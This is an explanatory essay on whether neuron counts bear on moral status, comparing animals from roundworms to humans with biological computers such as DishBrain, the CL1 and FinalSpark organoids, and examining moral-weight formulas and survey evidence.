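# Neuron counts and moral status: what mice and smaller animals tell us about biological computers

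## The question and the neuron counts behind it

A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system, and most people accept that it can suffer. Hardly anyone believes that a single neuron can. Many animals fall between the two. Small fish have a few million neurons, the honeybee just under one million, the fruit fly about 140,000, and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* 302. If the mouse matters morally and the single neuron does not, something changes between them, but it is not obvious what changes or at what point. Until recently this question concerned only animals, but it now also concerns biological computers, devices that send signals to living neurons and use the responses to do a task, because commercial models each hold about 200,000 human neurons, more than a fruit fly has and fewer than a honeybee.

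Suppose a surgeon could remove a mouse's neurons one at a time. No single removal would seem to end the animal's capacity to suffer, yet the capacity would be gone once the last neuron was removed. There may be an exact threshold that nobody can locate, or a range in which the mouse neither clearly has the capacity nor clearly lacks it. The capacity may instead shrink with each removal and disappear only with the last neuron. Neuron count may also be the wrong measure, because the surgeon is removing particular circuits too, and losing a critical thousand neurons could reduce the capacity more than losing a million others.

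### Terms, and three questions that people run together

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, even if, like a newborn baby, it cannot act morally itself. Most writers on small brains think sentience makes a being a moral patient. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. This good or bad quality is called valence. A creature that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would have experiences without being sentient. Some neuroscientists use "sentient" much more broadly, for any system that responds to stimuli. Even a thermostat does that, so being sentient in this broad sense implies nothing about moral status.

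Two more terms describe how moral status might change as neuron counts fall. A threshold is a level of some property below which a being is not a moral patient. The property could be the number of neurons, but it could also be a kind of wiring or an ability. Moral weight is how much a moral patient's interests count compared with a human's.

Neuron counts enter the debate over three questions, which writers often confuse: whether a being is sentient, how likely it is to be sentient on present evidence, and how much its interests count if it is. The second differs from the first because it is partly about our ignorance. Suppose somebody assigns shrimp the number 0.01. If this is the probability that shrimp are sentient, then injuring a million of them has a 99% chance of harming nobody and a 1% chance of doing a million full-sized harms. If it is a moral weight, the same act is certain to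 do a million small harms, together equal to 10,000 full-sized ones. The expected total is the same, but a cautious regulator may well treat the two cases differently. Different findings would also change the number in each case. Seeing a shrimp tend its wounds gives us evidence about the probability, but not necessarily about the weight.

There is at least one good reason to expect a minimum number of neurons. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compared the welfare of different species in 2021 and 2022, argues that pain seems to require some representation of the body in space, some ability to register intensity and some connection to behaviour. Each of these requires processing by neurons. We can conclude from this that the minimum is above one, but not whether it is fifty or fifty million. To narrow that range, we need to know how many neurons animals have.

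### How researchers count neurons

A neuron receives signals from other cells and, if enough of them arrive together, fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a thin fibre. It passes the signal on at a junction called a synapse, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Almost all animals have neurons. *How many neurons are there?* (Ray, 2017) gives sponges and the flat, gelatinous *Trichoplax* as the exceptions. Brains also contain other cells, mostly glia, which support and supply the neurons, so a count of all brain cells is higher than a count of neurons alone.

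Counting 70 million cells one by one is impractical, so the usual method, the isotropic fractionator, turns the brain into a liquid and counts a sample of it. Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, used it on 80 Mozambique tilapia. They divided each fresh brain into regions, preserved the pieces, and ground each piece in a detergent solution that dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. They stained the nuclei with a dye, counted them in four small samples under a microscope, and scaled the count to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells. They then added an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei per sample to find the share that carried it.

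Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, took only the first of the two steps with eleven species of fish, so they have totals for all brain cells but not for neurons. The second step misses some neurons because they do not make the protein. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of eight carnivoran species, mentions the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, and treats the undercount as negligible for totals.

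In stereology, an older technique, researchers count the neurons in a sample of thin slices instead of dissolving the tissue, then scale up. The two methods have given similar results in several comparisons, but not always. For the cerebral cortex of the minke whale, the dissolving method gives 3.2 billion neurons and stereology gives 12.8 billion, a fourfold gap that Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues set out to investigate in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025).

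Researchers can avoid sampling when a nervous system is very small. They cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every cell from one slice to the next. This produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them, and an exact neuron count for that one animal. They have done this for *C. elegans* and for the brain of the adult fruit fly. Mapping a whole mouse brain this way is a much larger task. *Connectomes*, a review of such maps, describes a coarser mouse connectome, which began as a chart of 240 connections within the cortex and does not trace individual cells.

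### What the counts are

Even the best-known neuron count is uncertain. Neuroscientists usually say the human brain has 86 billion neurons, a figure from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the published average, spread and range to work out the four individual counts, which were about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average man is 73 to 99 billion. The only other such study he could find covered five elderly women and gave an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Neither age nor sex nor brain weight clearly explains the difference. Roberto Lent, whose group carried out the second study, still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), where he responds to criticism of the small samples.

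About 16 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The review also reports average cortical counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies. Most of the brain's other neurons, about 69 billion by the usual estimates, are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

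Most published totals for the mouse brain range from 68 to 71 million neurons, about 14 million of them in the cortex, and *Connectomes* gives 75 million. The best study of variation between individual mice, *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015), found fewer. The researchers dissolved the brains of 19 male mice born in the same week and found an average of 47.5 million neurons, or about 50 million with the olfactory bulb. Without the bulb, the totals ranged from 38.9 to 63.6 million. Heavier mice did not have more neurons than lighter ones.

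In *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues (2018) estimated the number of cells in each of 737 regions, having found that earlier counts covered only about 4% of regions and often differed by as much as threefold. They took the overall total from a whole-brain count in Herculano-Houzel's earlier work, as *A method to estimate the cellular composition of the mouse brain* explains, so their agreement with that count is not an independent check on it.

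In the table below, "commonly quoted" marks round figures in general circulation, which deserve less trust than the direct counts.

| Animal | Part of the nervous system | Neurons | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Whole brain | About 86 billion; estimates of the average run from 61 to 99 billion | Goriely |
| Human | Cerebral cortex | About 16 billion | *The uniqueness of the human brain* |
| Human | Cerebellum | About 69 billion | Commonly quoted |
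| Golden hamster | Whole brain | About 90 million | Commonly quoted |
| Mouse | Whole brain | 68 to 71 million | Commonly quoted |
| Mouse | Brain without olfactory bulb | 47.5 million on average (38.9 to 63.6 million) | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Mouse | Cerebral cortex | About 14 million; 9.9 million in the 19 mice | Commonly quoted; Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Mozambique tilapia, up to 34 g | Brain without olfactory bulbs | 0.58 to 16.4 million | Teles and colleagues |
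| Zebrafish, adult | Whole brain | Below 8.9 million, the count for brain cells of all kinds | Estienne and colleagues |
| Honeybee | Brain | About 960,000 | Commonly quoted |
| Fruit fly, adult | Brain | About 140,000 | Commonly quoted |
| Zebrafish, larva | Brain | About 100,000 | Commonly quoted |
| *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system | 302 | Commonly quoted, from tracing every cell |

The second column matters as much as the third. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons in its brain, three times the human figure, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. Anyone who ranks animals by neuron count has to say which neurons they are counting, because the choice can reverse the ranking.

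The tilapia raise a different problem, because their neuron counts vary widely within one species. Teles and colleagues raised fish of the same age in tanks holding 15, 30, 60 or 120 animals and sampled them at 5 and 12 months. Crowded fish stayed small and ended up with fewer neurons. Across the whole group, the counts differed 28-fold, from about 584,000 to 16.4 million. A moral threshold anywhere between one and ten million neurons would place some of these fish above it and others below, and the standing of some would depend on how crowded their tank was. An advocate of such a threshold could accept that consequence or reply that the threshold applies to species, not individuals. But the second reply gives up the idea that what matters about an animal is how many neurons it has.

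### The dispute over farmed fish

The uncertainty matters most for fish. People kill more than 50 billion farmed fish a year, so even a modest error per animal adds up to a very large one in a formula that converts neuron counts into moral weight. Ray-finned fishes, the group that includes salmon and trout, make up nearly half of all living vertebrates, yet biologists know little about the diversity of their brains, according to Harvard University's *A Skull Full of Surprises* (2026). For years the only published neuron counts for these fishes came from aquarium species that weigh less than a gram, while the common farmed species grow to a kilogram or more.

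Some people have used the zebrafish's neuron count for much larger fish. FoodImpacts, an online calculator that ranks animal foods by climate damage and suffering, gives a 3 kg salmon 10 million neurons, the number usually quoted for a 0.75 g zebrafish. In a 2022 paper on the moral weights of animals, Richard Bruns and Jim Davies estimated 8 to 64 million from the mass of the salmon's brain. The lower end is hard to believe because it gives the salmon fewer neurons than the usual figure for a fish 4,000 times lighter.

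Another approach extrapolates from body weight. A curve fitted to data for 131 animal species predicts 1.9 billion neurons for the salmon. Most of the heavier species behind that curve are mammals and birds, whose brains are around fifteen times as large as those of fish of the same weight. One proposed correction therefore divides by fifteen, which gives about 130 million neurons for a salmon and 74 million for a 1.5 kg carp. This assumes that fish pack their neurons no more tightly than mammals and birds do. But Estienne and colleagues found that fish brains are denser in brain cells as a whole, and hold more cells than the brains of rodents of similar body weight. The corrected estimates may therefore be too low.

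Direct counts have since undermined the starting point too. The zebrafish that Estienne and colleagues examined weighed 0.73 g on average and had 8.9 million brain cells in total, so 10 million neurons is too many for a fish of that size, unless the older and newer methods give very different results. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill used a total of 39 million brain cells for the cleaner fish and assumed that about half were neurons. In tilapia the share is closer to a third, which would lower his estimate from 20 million neurons to 13 million.

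The same data raise the estimates for large fish. The brown trout that Estienne and colleagues sampled weighed 177 g on average and had 101 million brain cells. If a third of those are neurons, as in tilapia, the trout had about 34 million neurons. In the tilapia that Teles and colleagues raised, the number of neurons grew roughly with the square root of body weight. If trout and salmon follow the same rule, a 3 kg salmon would have about 140 million, twice the usual figure for a mouse. This calculation is rough because it takes both the share of neurons and the growth rule from a different family of fish, and its closeness to the earlier 130 million may well be luck. Still, it suggests that 10 million is too low by a factor of ten or more.

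A count of neurons in full-grown farmed fish would settle the matter, and the method for it exists. Závorka, Höjesjö and colleagues (2026), in *Deficiency of vital organic nutrients in ecosystems limits brain development and fitness*, used it on 109 juvenile brown trout to test whether a poor diet reduces the number of neurons, and found no such effect. However, a market-sized salmon is far heavier than these juveniles.

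### Four views of what the numbers mean

Better counts would not end the argument, because people who agree on the counts still disagree about what follows from them. On the number view, the more neurons a being has, the more its experience matters morally, and a being may have too few to matter at all. On the structure view, the neurons must form the right kind of circuit, which a small brain can have and a much larger mass of tissue can lack. On the behaviour view, the best guide is what an animal does, such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid harm, and the neuron count is at most weak evidence. On a fourth view, consciousness fades as nervous systems get smaller but never disappears, so even the worm, with its 302 neurons, may matter a little.

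## What biological computers are made of and what they have done

People usually debate these four views with animals in mind. To apply them to a biological computer, we need to know what it contains and how much of its work the living cells do. Every biological computer combines neurons, a chip that stimulates them and records their firing, and ordinary software that connects the chip to a task. In some well-known demonstrations, the software does a large share of the work.

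### From stem cells to a working device

The human neurons in Cortical Labs' commercial device start as skin or blood cells from adult donors, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Technicians reprogram these into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any cell type. They then turn the stem cells into neurons, either by adding chemicals in a set order or by switching on a gene that drives this change. The chemical method takes two to three months to produce a culture that fires in coordinated bursts, while the gene method takes two to three weeks.

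Technicians spread neurons over a microelectrode array, a chip covered in tiny metal contacts. The neurons grow fibres, form synapses with their neighbours and begin to fire without any outside signal. Each contact can deliver a small electrical pulse that makes nearby neurons more likely to fire, and can also detect the voltage change when they do.

Software then runs a loop, which *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) divides into four steps. An encoder turns information about the task into a pattern of pulses. The culture responds by firing. A decoder turns the firing into an output, such as a move in a game. Finally, the software sends further pulses that depend on how good the output was, and these may change how the culture responds next time. Leaving out the feedback, the loop is y = d(b(e(x))), where x is the input, y the output, e the encoder, b the culture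 and d the decoder. If e and d stay fixed while performance improves, the improvement must come from b. If the software also learns, it is much harder to tell what the cells contributed.

### DishBrain and the game of Pong

The best-known experiment of this kind had a fixed encoder and almost no processing in the decoder. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected cultures of living neurons, grown in flat layers, to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. They called the system DishBrain. They placed about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million human cells grown from stem cells, on each chip. Some of these were glia and some will have died, so the number of working neurons was probably lower, though news reports usually say DishBrain had 800,000 neurons. For the last experiments, the researchers also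 made cultures from 100,000 human neurons and 25,000 supporting cells.

The cells received the ball's position as electrical pulses from eight electrodes in one area of the culture. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 per second when it reached the paddle's side. Every hundredth of a second, the software counted the firing in two other sets of regions and moved the paddle up or down, depending on which set was more active. It also rescaled the two counts, because uneven firing would otherwise have sent the paddle straight to one edge.

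When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, followed by a four-second pause. A new ball then started moving in a random direction. This design came from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's co-authors. It holds that living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. If so, neurons should change their firing in ways that avoid random input, and here the only way to avoid it was to hit the ball.

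Kagan and colleagues also mention a more mechanical explanation, which requires no prediction or preference. Rapid, regular pulses may stabilise the connections that were active just before a hit, while irregular pulses disrupt those that were active before a miss. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in this experiment because the signal after a miss was less predictable than the signal after a hit, but also had twice the voltage and lasted forty times as long. Whether random pulses could feel bad to a culture is a further question, which depends on how far the comparison with animals holds.

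The main test covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes. The researchers compared the mouse and human cultures with chips that held only nutrient fluid, with cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, and with a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures that received signals had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. Human kidney cells, which do not fire, did not improve either.

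The researchers report the improvement as t values of 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. A t value compares a change with the scatter in the data, so these figures make luck an unlikely explanation but do not measure how well the cultures played. Any rally of more than three hits counted as long, which is a low standard. The human cultures also started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their gain was catching up. In the last 15 minutes, they had longer average rallies than every control group, but not significantly more long rallies than the empty chips. The researchers did not assign cultures to conditions at random, and they knew which condition they were running.

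A second experiment of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual signals. For others, all stimulation stopped for a while after a miss. For a third group, the ball bounced off the back wall and play continued, so missing had no consequence. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved over time, although those that got silence did better than those that got no feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for the cultures to improve without some consequence for missing it. Kagan and colleagues also found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start over at each session.

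### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", but Kagan and colleagues meant this only in the broad sense of being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The researchers did not test whether anything felt good or bad to the cultures, and their results provide no direct evidence about this.

In 2023, a group of neuroscientists replied in *Neuron*, where the paper had appeared, with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. They argued that the experiment did not support claims of either intelligence or sentience. Kagan and colleagues defended their wording in the same journal. When the paper came out, the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, had published a milder version of this criticism. One scientist found the work useful but unsurprising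 and described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

Hon Weng Chong, founder of Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, also separates the two senses. In *Living computers*, an interview by Michael Frazis, he accepts the broad definition but points out that a single-celled paramecium meets it by swimming away when disturbed. He does not consider that consciousness, and he does not believe his company's devices are conscious either, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Still, the two sides disagree much less about what the cultures did than about what to call it.

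### The CL1 and the search for a smaller network

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a device that typically holds about 200,000 human neurons. TechSpot reports that the chip has 59 electrodes, while Chong reports 64. The neurons sit in a sealed chamber with a life-support system that regulates gases and temperature and filters out waste. They survive for up to six months under ideal conditions. A single unit costs about $35,000, and the company shipped its first 115 in 2025. It also sells racks of 30 and lets people run experiments on its machines over the internet.

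The CL1 has about a quarter as many cells as DishBrain because the company stopped trying to make its cultures bigger. After the Pong experiment worked, Chong says in *Living computers*, the team began to explore "how small we could go while still maintaining functionality". His reasons are that smaller networks are easier to understand, cheaper to produce and easier to copy. The team is also testing chips with tiny wells and channels that control which neurons can connect, and Chong says this structure improves the output. If he is right, a later device could do more with fewer neurons, and neuron count would be a poor guide to what such devices can do.

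The most systematic test of the CL1 so far suggests that learning depends heavily on how the software stimulates the cells. Zhou and colleagues, who work at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The signal to the culture indicated only whether the smell of food was strongest straight ahead, to the left, or in either of the other two directions (right or behind). The culture's firing then determined whether the agent moved forward, left or right. The team tried about 1,300 combinations of settings, such as pulse strength and frequency, over more than 4,000 hours, and 12 of them led to consistent learning.

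With that many attempts, some settings will look good by luck. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by retesting the best 64 four times each. With the final twelve, the cultures scored higher than a Deep Q-Network, a standard program that learns by trial and error, after the same number of moves. Such programs normally train on far more moves, and the researchers kept the task simple partly so that ordinary software could do it well. The result is evidence that the cultures learn quickly at the start, but it doesn't show that they end up better.

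### What the neurons did in Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. Sean Cole, a computer science student at the University of Sussex, had built the system and published his code and notes. According to Cole's *doom-neuron*, the neurons receive electrical pulses rather than the image on the screen. A convolutional network, an artificial neural network for processing images, extracts features from the screen. The encoder combines these with measured distances to the walls and chooses which electrodes to pulse, how often and how strongly. The neurons fire in response, and a decoder converts the firing into moves by multiplying the spike count from each channel by a weight and adding up the results.

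Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs said that the neurons played Doom "a lot like a beginner" and died often in the game (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). It is harder to tell whether the neurons learned anything, because the software was learning too, unlike in DishBrain. A conventional training program adjusted the encoder to earn more reward, and by default it could also adjust the decoder's weights.

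Cole answers that learning stopped when he replaced the neurons' firing with random numbers or zeros. Chong says that the system no longer plays without the cells. Buntz writes that the game "still plays" under the same replacement. These accounts may be compatible, because the program can keep making moves without getting better at the game. The test shows only that useful information has to pass through the place where the neurons sit. A cable in the same place would give the same result, because cutting it would also stop the learning.

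*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes running Cole's code with simulated signals in place of a living culture. In the larger set of 451 runs, the program passed a modest score in 27% of runs with the signal intact, 7% when random noise replaced it, and 8% when there was no signal. Buntz concludes that the decoder was not simply ignoring its input. Cole offers the same pattern as evidence that the neurons learned, but since it also appeared without neurons, it cannot establish that they did.

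Cole got better evidence from a different test, in which he froze the encoder and the reward still went up. That rules out changes to the encoder as the source of the improvement, but the decoder could still be responsible, and Cole does not mention freezing both at once. He kept the decoder simple because a more complex one tended to determine the moves by itself. Settling the matter would require freezing both and comparing a living culture with a simulated one.

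On present evidence, the neurons turned one pattern of pulses into another that still carried enough information to guide the game. They may also have changed in ways that improved the play, but nobody has shown this. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* concludes that the cells do seem to have learned something, but adds that the software might have played better without them.

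### Organoids that sort Braille letters

Other devices use neural organoids, small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, keeps organoids alive on electrode arrays and lets researchers stimulate them over the internet. Its platform holds four arrays with four organoids each, and each organoid rests on eight electrodes. The organoids are about half a millimetre across and stay active for up to about 100 days.

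Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) used this platform in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, which attracted wide attention in 2026 under headlines such as McRae's *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (2026). A robot arm slid a touch sensor over the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet, ten times at each of five depths. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, converted the activity in each into pulses for one electrode, and counted the firing at each electrode over the next half second. A conventional classifier, a program that learns to sort data into categories, then predicted the letter from the counts.

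With one organoid, the classifier was right 61% of the time on average, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Combining the counts from three organoids raised its accuracy to 83%. Only the classifier was trained, and the organoids received no feedback, so they did not learn to read.

Liu and colleagues also gave the classifier the original pulse patterns, without organoids, and it reached 82% accuracy. The organoids had therefore preserved the information about the letters but hardly added to it. They did seem to help when the researchers corrupted half of the channels. With one kind of random noise, for example, accuracy stayed at 83% with three organoids but fell to 55% without them. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a real contribution from the tissue. However, three organoids also provide three versions of the same message, and such redundancy protects against errors in any medium.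 A fairer comparison would give the classifier three separately corrupted copies of the pulse pattern.

### Why organoids stay small

FinalSpark's organoids are small even for organoids, but no organoid grows beyond a few millimetres without help, because organoids have no working blood vessels. Almost every neuron in a brain is within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary, whereas oxygen and nutrients have to diffuse into an organoid from its surface, and the outer cells use them up on the way.

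If a ball of tissue uses oxygen evenly throughout, some will reach the centre only while R² is less than 6DC/M, where R is the ball's radius, D is oxygen's diffusion coefficient, C is the oxygen concentration at the surface and M is the rate at which the tissue uses oxygen. Typical values for adult brain tissue give a maximum radius of about a third of a millimetre, which is close to the size of FinalSpark's organoids. Young tissue uses less oxygen, so it can grow larger. Because the radius is squared, doubling the ball's width requires four times the oxygen concentration at the surface.

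Organoids that outgrow the limit usually survive as a living shell around a dead core. Researchers can delay the core's death by stirring the fluid, slicing the tissue or keeping one side of it exposed to air. Growing much larger organoids would require blood vessels or a substitute. A flat culture avoids the problem because every cell is close to the fluid, but it can add neurons only by spreading over a larger area.

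### The devices beside animals

The table pairs each device with the animal closest to it in neuron count. The figures for the organoid, the leech and the ant are commonly quoted round numbers.

| Device | Cells | Closest animal |
|---|---|---|
| DishBrain, mouse cells | About 800,000 cells of all kinds | Honeybee, about 960,000 neurons |
| DishBrain, human cells, main experiment | About 1 million cells of all kinds | Honeybee, about 960,000 |
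| DishBrain, smaller human cultures | About 100,000 neurons | Zebrafish larva, about 100,000 |
| CL1 | About 200,000 neurons | Ant, about 250,000; fruit fly, about 140,000 |
| FinalSpark organoid | About 10,000 neurons | Medicinal leech, about 10,000 |

No device has nearly as many neurons as a mouse brain, which has about as many as 350 CL1s. Neuron counts for devices are also less reliable than those for animals, because most are counts of the cells put on the chip rather than of the neurons alive on a given day. Not all of those neurons take part in the task. Chong says in *Living computers* that the company's electrodes interact with only a small portion of the culture.

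## The view that the number of neurons matters

On neuron count alone, a CL1 ranks a little above a fruit fly and far below a mouse. Whether this ranking matters morally depends on why the number of neurons should matter. People who count neurons usually treat the count as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as how much suffering or pleasure an animal can feel. Hardly anyone thinks that neurons are valuable in themselves.

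### The case for counting

The argument from pain supports having more than a bare minimum of neurons. Extra neurons can help an animal locate damage, register how bad it is and respond more precisely, for example by telling similar injuries apart or by responding differently when it is hungry or in danger. Adam Shriver accepts this in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Rethink Priorities' full report on the subject, but he rejects most of what people infer from it.

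Neuron counts also correlate with some mental abilities. Biologists long compared species by brain size relative to body size. That measure ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whom Shriver quotes, reports that researchers have begun to favour the absolute number of cortical neurons and connections, or absolute brain size, as a predictor of ability.

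The third attraction is practical. Economists' cost-benefit analyses usually leave out animals' welfare, which in effect gives every animal a weight of zero. Budolfson and Spears proposed in 2020 that economists could use neuron counts to compare how much well-being different species are capable of, much as they already use consumption to compare the well-being of people. Consumption is an imperfect measure of happiness, but it is available for large populations and is better than nothing.

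A rough proxy for moral status is sometimes enough to compare two choices. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used neuron counts to compare eating beef with eating chicken. A cow provides about 405,000 calories of meat and a chicken about 3,000, so replacing the meat of one cow takes 135 chickens. By his estimates, a cow has six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken. Eating beef therefore does less harm to the animals killed, unless a cow matters more than 135 times as much as a chicken.

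William MacAskill applied the idea on a larger scale in *What We Owe the Future*. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, he used figures of 50,000 neurons for a beetle, 200 million for a chicken and 80 billion for a human. By his totals, humanity outweighs all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one, but wild fish outweigh humanity by seventeen to one. MacAskill called the method a very rough heuristic, and in a draft of the book he wrote that he could not tell whether it gave human experience too much or too little weight.

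### Chong's claim about complexity

Hon Weng Chong of Cortical Labs told Thought Economics that consciousness "arises from sufficient complexity in a system" and that his cultures are not complex enough to have it. He seems to expect that to change with development, at least in principle. iTnews' *Cortical Labs plots out next steps* quotes him saying that the neurons "will turn into a brain", and that a brain's emergent properties include intelligence and "somewhat consciousness as well".

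Chong does not think that the number of neurons is enough. In *Living computers*, he points out that a chihuahua is not much less intelligent than a Great Dane, and that elephants have more neurons than humans but are less capable at most things. He doubts that the CL1 is conscious, citing both its 200,000 neurons and its lack of a brain's structure. When his interviewer asks where consciousness begins between one neuron and a whole brain, Chong replies that "we do not have a clear answer".

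Without a measure of complexity, nobody can check whether the cultures have enough of it. If the measure is the number of neurons and a CL1 has too few, then so does a fruit fly, which has fewer. If the measure is how the neurons connect, the CL1's low count does not show that it lacks consciousness. Schleisman and Levin, in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, challenge the premise that consciousness emerges from complex matter, which they say researchers often assume without stating it.

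### Threshold, weight and probability

The claim that neuron count matters can take three forms, and they have different consequences for a device with 200,000 neurons.

On the threshold version, a being is a moral patient if and only if it has at least some number N* of neurons. This does not determine how much the beings that meet the threshold matter. If N* were one million, a mouse would qualify, but a CL1 and a honeybee would not. If N* were 150,000, the CL1 would qualify and the fruit fly would fall just short.

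On the weight version, every being with neurons counts for something, and how much it counts depends on a formula such as

w = (N / N_human)^a

where w is the moral weight, N_human is 86 billion, and a is an exponent that determines how quickly the weight falls as the neuron count falls. If a is 1, weight is proportional to neuron count, so an animal with a hundredth of our neurons has a hundredth of our weight. If a is 0.5, weight follows the square root, and the same animal has a tenth of our weight. If a is 0, the count makes no difference and every being has a weight of 1.

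| | Neurons | Weight if a = 1 | Weight if a = 0.5 | Increase from the change in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 0.0008 | 0.029 | 35-fold |
| CL1 culture | 200,000 | 0.0000023 | 0.0015 | 660-fold |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.0000016 | 0.0013 | 780-fold |

If the exponent a is 1, one human has the same weight as 430,000 cultures, and one mouse equals 355. If a is 0.5, one human equals only about 660 cultures, and one mouse equals 19. These comparisons assume that the weights of separate devices can be added together.

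The choice of exponent can affect an animal's moral weight more than an error in its neuron count. Estimates for a 3 kg salmon run from 10 million neurons to about 140 million. This difference changes the fish's moral weight 14-fold if a is 1, but less than fourfold if a is 0.5. With the higher count, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 raises the moral weight about 25-fold. MacAskill's totals are just as sensitive to the exponent. With his neuron counts, the roughly 25 billion chickens alive at any time have the combined moral weight of about 63 million people if a is 1, and 1.25 billion people, roughly a sixth of humanity, if a is 0.5.

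As Shriver notes, people who use neuron counts generally assume that the relationship is linear (a = 1). This is the simplest assumption, but its simplicity isn't evidence that it's correct, and nobody has measured a.

On the probability version, a higher neuron count makes it more likely that a being is sentient. This can follow from the threshold version. If someone believes that the threshold N* exists but doesn't know where it is, their probability that a being with N neurons is a moral patient is their probability that N* is no greater than N, which rises as N rises. Multiplying a low probability by a low weight from the weight formula discounts small animals twice for having few neurons, so there should be a separate reason for each discount.

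### Do people's moral judgements follow neuron counts?

Some support for the weight version comes from surveys. In 2019 Alexander asked his Tumblr followers how many animals of various species were equal in moral value to one adult human, and got 50 responses. In *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), he reported that the median answers were close to the ratios of human to animal cortical neurons. For example, a human has about 53 times as many cortical neurons as a cow, and the median respondent thought that 50 cows equalled one human.

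A reader known as Tibbar then put similar questions to 263 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They valued animals much more highly, and in *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number*, Alexander withdrew part of his claim. David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities investigated the discrepancy by surveying 526 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. In *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number*, Alexander withdrew part of the retraction because of their results.

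The table shows Moss and Sleegers' recalculated figures for how many animals the median respondent considered equal to one human. "Refusals" are answers that no number of these animals would equal a human.

| Animal | Human cortical neurons divided by the animal's | Alexander, 50 people, with refusals | Tibbar, 263 people | Moss and Sleegers, 526 people, with refusals | Moss and Sleegers, without refusals |
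|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 40 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns come from the same respondents and differ only in how the researchers handled refusals. The medians resemble Alexander's if refusals count as higher than any number, and resemble Tibbar's, whose survey did not offer refusal as an answer, if the researchers leave them out. Leaving them out biases the results, because the respondents who remain are those who value the species most, and a different group remains for each species.

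Moss and Sleegers concluded that neither set of medians represents people's views well, because the answers varied so much. Depending on the species, 14% to 33% of respondents gave one animal the same value as a human, while 18% to 32% said no number of animals would be enough.

The correlation with neuron counts was high in all the surveys, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. When Moss and Sleegers replaced the values with a ranking from one to six, the correlation was just as high. The respondents ranked the species in roughly the order of their neuron counts, but many other measures might produce a similar order. Shriver suggests cuteness, which would also place chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp. The neuron figure for lobsters is also not really cortical, because lobsters have no cortex.

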